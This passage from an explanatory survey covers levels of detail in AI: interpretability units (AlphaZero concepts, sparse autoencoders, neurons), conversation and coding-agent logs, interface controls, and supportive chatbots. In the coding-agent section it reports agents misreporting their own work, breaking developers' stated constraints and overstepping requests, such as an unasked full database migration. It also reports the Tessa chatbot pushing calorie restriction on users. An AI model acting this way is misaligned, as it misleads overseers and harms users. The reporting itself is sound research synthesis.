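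In these experiments the model could read the new words but not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers a model uses to produce the new word, and teaches the word through questions about an unwanted trait. The researchers then use the word as the model's standing instruction during further training and delete it before release, hoping that this will also remove the trait.

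A model's descriptions of itself may also miss much of what it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can put a limited set of their representations into words, but not the much larger amount of other processing they do.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples before anyone names it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They looked for concepts behind its plans in three steps:

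1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths preferred different moves, which favors ideas that it learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several worse lines that it had considered.
3. They searched for a direction in the network's internal activations that separated the preferred line from the worse ones.

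If v is the direction and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same point in a better and a worse line, the condition is

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If v is (2, 0, −1), activations of (3, 5, 1) score 5 and activations of (2, 9, 0) score 4. For plans that work by avoiding something, the method reverses the inequality. Among the directions that meet the condition, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

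Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions. They eliminated 97.6% of the concepts this way. The test partly filters concepts by granularity, because a concept too narrow to apply to new positions can't help the student.

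A second filter kept concepts that the researchers could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. It removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and attempted new ones based on the same concepts. Converted from percentages into puzzles, their scores were:

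| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 25% to 46%. This is encouraging, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned its general style instead of particular concepts. The grandmasters' results had no comparison with random positions, which could separate these two explanations for the student network. The new puzzles may also have been easier, since difficulty varied.

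One concept from AlphaZero combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats, because the pawn move creates a weakness that makes a later queen sacrifice work. "Provoke a weakness" is too broad to identify the concept, since strong players already do that, and the exact moves are too narrow to apply to another game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before and two of four afterwards. Examples let a player look for the right level of generality without a definition, but two players who learned the concept this way would still have no short way to discuss it.

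### Sparse autoencoders

AlphaZero's concepts came from comparing particular lines of play. To list the concepts in a language model more systematically, researchers first have to decide which parts of the network to label. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons, the obvious choice, weren't natural units for people to understand, because many of them respond to inputs that are unrelated to each other.

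The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 means "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 means "apple", so looking at either neuron alone would be confusing.

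A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle such combinations. It takes the activations x at one point in the model and rebuilds them from a dictionary of directions, which researchers call features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

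The second part penalizes activity, so most features are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common. They also choose λ and the size of the dictionary. Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, had up to 34 million features.

The dictionary's size affects how finely its features divide things. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a very small language model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one responded mostly to the letters, another mostly to the digits, and the third to strings that turned out to encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles dividing "dog" into breeds, except that nobody had asked for the distinction about encoded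 text.

Splitting can be harmful because the penalty on activity can prevent the finer features from refining the coarser ones. Suppose a model represents a dalmatian by adding a "dog" direction and a "spotted" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A dictionary with those two features needs a strength of 1 for each, so the total activity is 2. A single "dalmatian" feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of about 1.41. Training favors the single feature because its total activity is lower, and the "dog" feature then stays at zero for dalmatians.

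David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it feature absorption. For instance, they found a feature for words starting with "s" that did not respond to "short" because a feature for that word responded instead. An auditor who trusted the label "dog" would wrongly conclude that a model processing text about a dalmatian was not using the concept of a dog.

In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of concepts that can't be broken down further. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some only replaced existing features, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on another one's features. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so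 features in a large dictionary can sometimes be broken down further. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

Directions may also not be the right unit. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model toward a different task when added at each of four strengths. This is a problem for labeling directions, because a feature's strength is supposed to show how much of one concept is present. But Hewitt trained the direction to have these effects, so the result shows that such directions are possible, not that they are common in dictionaries.

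### Nested dictionaries and description length

One response to splitting and absorption is to learn several levels of concepts together. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders train a series of dictionaries in which each contains the smaller ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest dictionary may have no separate feature for dalmatians, so a general feature that skips them would make its reconstruction worse. It therefore tends to learn general concepts, while the larger dictionaries add finer ones. Bart Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that this reduced absorption but made the reconstruction slightly less accurate. Someone still has to choose the dictionary sizes and which level to read.

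Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a criterion for that choice in 2024. They treat the features as a code for sending activations to someone else and prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest message for a given accuracy. Roughly, the length is the number of active features multiplied by the bits needed to name each one and state its strength. These made-up dictionaries are equally accurate and use 8 bits for each strength:

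| Features in the dictionary | Bits to name one | Active at once | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 20 | 360 |
| 16,384 | 14 | 15 | 330 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 13 | 364 |

Description length favors the middle-sized dictionary. The largest dictionary uses the fewest active features, but picking out one feature from a million takes more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this approach on images of handwritten digits. Features that were substantial line segments gave shorter descriptions than tiny fragments or whole memorized digits.

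This is a sensible way to stop a dictionary from splitting its features forever, but the result depends on how accurate someone decides the reconstruction has to be. It also measures the number of bits needed to send a message to a receiver who already knows the dictionary. A person would have to learn what the 16,384 features mean, and even an explanation with 37 concepts can be overwhelming. The shortest code for a model's activations may also drop distinctions that matter to a user.

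### Back to individual neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity its "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what one counts as "one thing" and how much weak activity one includes.

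What counts as one job also depends on whether we look at a neuron's inputs or its effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the output, although the inputs seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

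Other results weaken the case for learned dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using a neuron's description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also found that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

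Neurons are practical units because everyone who studies a model works with the same ones, whereas each new dictionary gives a different list of features. But neurons don't provide a natural level of detail. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. This closely resembles feature splitting, except that the granularity depends on the size of the network rather than the dictionary.

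An explanation in neurons can also be extremely long. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's specialized sections while raising its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to meet that standard. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These results are consistent with Cammarata's 90% estimate, which is about what each neuron does, but anyone explaining an answer to a person would have to group those neurons and name the groups.

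Dictionaries may also remain useful for other parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons but thinks it occurs in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The best unit for safety work seems to depend on the task. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

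## Levels of detail in systems people use

Most people who use an AI model read its words and never look at its neurons. If the words are too general or too detailed, they have to notice and ask for a different level of detail. Researchers have counted such corrections in saved conversations. These records show how often people have to steer an AI system in ordinary use, but they seldom show the reason.

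### Clarification and repair in conversation logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared two kinds of conversation. In one, from the WildChat and Bing Chat logs, people talked to assistants built on OpenAI models. In the other, a person played the assistant. An AI model labeled what each turn was doing, and the researchers checked its labels on ten dialogues from each dataset. The percentages are shares of the user's or the assistant's turns:

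| What happened | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrected a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User put a request in other words | 5% | 4% |
| User asked for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant asked for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant said more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. People playing the assistant also asked in only 2% of their turns, yet their users had much less to correct. The human assistants may have understood more without asking, or they may have had easier requests, since the tasks differed.

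The last row doesn't measure how often answers were too detailed, because an assistant can also say too much by adding an example nobody wanted or answering a question the user hasn't asked yet. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts students' messages to ChatGPT, also groups different requests in a single category: those to explain an answer again, simplify it or expand it. One student in this category wanted the answer "in simpler words" and another wanted "more details about everything". A count of such messages can't show whether ChatGPT's answers tend to be too coarse or too fine.

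Shaikh and colleagues also found that problems cluster within conversations. In WildChat, 12% of first turns showed a problem such as a correction, but after one such turn, the chance of another in the next turn was 30%. They describe the failures as compounding. Early misunderstandings may well cause later ones, but the same pattern would appear if some requests were harder than others.

### Corrections to coding agents

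Newer logs come mostly from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed.

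Developers seem to correct agents routinely on the way to a result they accept, so these numbers don't mean that half the work was bad. An AI judge gave 87.5% of sessions in the dataset at least 50 points out of 100 for success. The 3% may also be atypical, since Anthropic has reported a much higher rate of agent stops from its own data.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what the corrections were about. They used 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. An episode can appear in more than one row:

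| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 3% |

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request. These cases make up about 12% of all episodes, so coarse instructions do cause trouble but are far from the main source of it. Agents broke stated constraints much more often, although in AM-Bench they almost always kept to them. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because AM-Bench counted all runs, while Tang and colleagues counted only cases where a developer complained, often in long sessions with many chances to break a constraint.

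Logs are much weaker evidence about causes. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of 27% of the episodes, and two human annotators gave the same causes for only 65% of a sample. The logs also don't show when developers fixed the code themselves without saying so. An AI model first proposed 29,896 episodes, but a second check rejected nearly half of them, sometimes because the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction.

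A lack of corrections is also hard to interpret. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 people, half of the participants answered clarifying questions before they received a response. This group wrote follow-up requests on 40% of trials, compared with 54% for the others. Many of the responses contained errors, and the group that answered questions reported fewer of them (30%, compared with 38%) and agreed more often with the paragraphs that contained them. Being asked questions may have made people trust the responses more than they should have, but in a log, the drop in follow-up requests would look like better understanding.

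### Developers' rules for reading requests

AI companies tell their models how to deal with gaps in requests. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording.

In some of Tang and colleagues' episodes, agents clearly read requests too liberally. Agents took a question about the code as permission to change it, and one turned a request to allow empty values in a single database column into a full migration. An agent would read too literally if it corrected a misspelled name in the file the user mentioned but left the same mistake in ten others.

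The rules help less when the competing readings are equally literal. In another episode, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. Both are ordinary ways to split up a long list, so the agent could not have worked out which one this developer meant from a general rule about how literally to read requests.

### File names in Claude Code

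A dispute about Claude Code shows how a small loss of detail can matter to people who supervise an agent. The program used to show the names of the files it was reading. In early 2026 Anthropic replaced the names with summary lines such as "Read 3 files", and users complained on the forum Hacker News. One wrote that the names had often helped them see when to interrupt and give Claude more context, which saved thousands of tokens.

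Suppose a project has eight files, two of which are relevant to a bug, and the agent opens one. If all eight are equally likely, the file's name carries three bits about which one it opened, and "Read 1 file" carries none. The developer only needs to know whether the file is relevant, which takes about 0.81 bits. But the agent can't report that, because it presumably opened the file thinking it was relevant. It has to give the finer detail, the file's name, because only the developer can judge whether the file is relevant.

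Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the agent's output could overwhelm people working in a terminal. The team changed "verbose mode" to show the file names again and moved fuller output behind a keyboard shortcut. Some users still wanted a separate setting for the file names. A developer who relies on a screen reader pointed out that screen reader users can't glance at hidden text, because the software either reads a line aloud or doesn't.

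These forum posts show what some users lost but not how many minded. Cherny wrote that the team wanted good defaults for the majority and plenty of customization for everyone else. In another post, Cherny explained that Claude Code had also stopped displaying the model's thinking because most people don't look at it, and that hiding it made the program faster. It is sensible to hide a detail by default if few people look at it, but how often people look at it is a poor measure of its value, because a developer who checks the file names only once a day may catch a serious mistake.

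Complaints also don't reliably show what has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced a month of reports about worse responses to three changes. One altered how much the model reasoned by default, another accidentally dropped its earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction meant to make it less wordy. A user who blamed bad code on the shorter answers might have been right, or one of the other two changes might have caused it. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), users had assumed that the problem was their own.

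### Controls for choosing a level

Claude Code's users could switch between views that Anthropic had designed. Min and colleagues, who reviewed 457 papers on interactive systems, describe several other ways to let people control detail:

- Semantic zooming changes what a display shows as the user zooms, as well as how large it is.
- An overview lists many items with a few facts about each, and a second view gives the rest for whichever item the user selects.
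- A "malleable" overview lets users choose which facts the list includes.
- A drawing program called WritLarge lets users treat the same sketch as pixels, pen strokes or a finished table, depending on what they want to edit.

The developers who complained were asking for something close to a malleable overview, which would have let them keep the file names and hide everything else. A single setting that ranges from brief to verbose doesn't allow that.

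Designers also have to decide what people see first. A well-known rule in data visualization is to give an overview, then let users zoom and filter, and show details on demand. Some researchers have proposed the reverse order for experts who already know the overall picture. Developers working on their own code often do, so a file name is more useful to them than a summary of the project. Beginners may need yet another order. One teaching method starts with concrete things such as apples and oranges and gradually replaces them with symbols.

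The review catalogs designs and excludes purely empirical studies, so it can't show which controls work best. The few trials of giving detail on request have found little benefit. Language models are also less predictable than a zoom control, which does the same thing every time, because "give me less detail" may produce a different level each time. Min and colleagues describe the model's level of abstraction as a moving target, which makes it hard for users to learn what to ask for.

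In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) suggest dividing what an agent announces into three levels: its immediate actions, its short-term plan and its overall goal. For a coding agent, these might be "opening the login file", "checking how passwords are stored" and "fixing the login bug". They advise designers not to mix levels in one message. This would keep messages consistent, but they haven't tested it, and mixing levels can be useful. For example, "Opening the login file to fix the login bug" combines an action with a goal, which lets a developer see at once whether the action makes sense.

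### The level at which to steer a supportive chatbot

Developers also choose a level of detail when they tell a model how to behave throughout a conversation. They can give it a value such as compassion, a role such as counselor, or rules about individual words. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) considers this choice for chatbots that offer emotional support. A broad role can leave too much of the model's behavior unspecified. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association deployed a chatbot called Tessa as a supportive companion, then took it offline after it steered users toward restricting calories and monitoring their weight.

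Ting and colleagues wanted a level of detail between a broad role and single words. They analyzed 7,515 support conversations and labeled each of the supporter's turns by what it did (asking, repeating back, acknowledging or advising) and whether it offered comfort or practical help. This gives eight combinations, such as "reflecting" (repeating someone's feelings back to them). They started with twelve kinds of helping skill but merged them into these four, partly because AI systems often use several in one turn.

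By these labels, AI supporters asked questions far more than human supporters did, and their odds of reflecting were only about one eleventh as high. Part of this difference may arise because each AI turn received only one label, for whichever part seemed dominant. A typical turn might repeat a feeling back, reassure the person and then ask a question. If the label usually went to the question, the reflection was not counted. Labeling each part might reveal a smaller difference.

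The researchers then steered a model one turn at a time. Before each reply, a program picked the next move at random, weighting each move by how often human supporters make it after the previous one. In counseling, for example, supporters follow a question about someone's feelings with a reflection about 30% of the time. This method brought the model's mix of moves 70% to 85% closer to the human mix than a simple description of the role did.

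Matching people at this level didn't guarantee a match at a finer one. Human counselors' turns averaged about 27 words, while the model's averaged 24 with the simple description and 20 with steering, so steering widened the gap in length. Ting and colleagues suggest combining levels, with values setting the overall aim, roles guiding each turn and finer features shaping the wording. They tested their method only in simulated conversations between AI systems, so we don't know whether it would help anyone in distress. A program that picks moves by their usual frequency could also ask another question when a person needs an answer.

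### Users who have not decided what they want

Most of these methods assume that users already know what they want and that the system has to find out. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often haven't decided yet. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood.

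Their argument is that people usually start a complex task with a loose idea and make it more specific as they work. Someone who asks for an essay may not yet know what they want to argue. An AI assistant that returns a finished draft has made those choices for them, and Jo and colleagues describe three things that can go wrong:

- The assistant acts before the person has worked out what they want.
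- The person is pleased with the result, but it doesn't serve their longer-term goals, as when a student gets answers without learning the material.
- The first draft becomes an anchor, and the person stops considering alternatives they might have preferred.

If this is right, some apparent granularity mismatches arise because the person doesn't yet have a level of detail in mind for the system to match. A question could have settled the pagination case, because the developer and the agent each had a design in mind, but someone who had never thought about how to divide a list could not answer it. Jo and colleagues therefore criticize training methods that use clarifying questions to recover a fixed goal. They tried two such systems on realistic requests and found that one often produced polished work too early, while the other tended to delay useful help by asking generic questions. They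 propose that a system should first identify the kind of task, then estimate how developed the person's thinking is, and leave more decisions to people at an early stage.

This position paper relies on earlier research and selected examples, and doesn't measure how often people haven't decided what they want. Its proposal could irritate people who know what they want, or who are happy to delegate details they don't care about. A draft can help someone make up their mind, because it is often easier to say what is wrong with an example than to describe a good one in advance. In Peng's experiment with image categories, people chose a suitable level of detail more reliably when they saw examples.

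The coding logs contain a little evidence on the other side. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent in detail. Users changed their goals partway through in only 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. But a developer who had settled for the agent's first idea would also seem to have a stable goal. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask people what they wanted before they saw a draft, or compare people who planned first with people who didn't.
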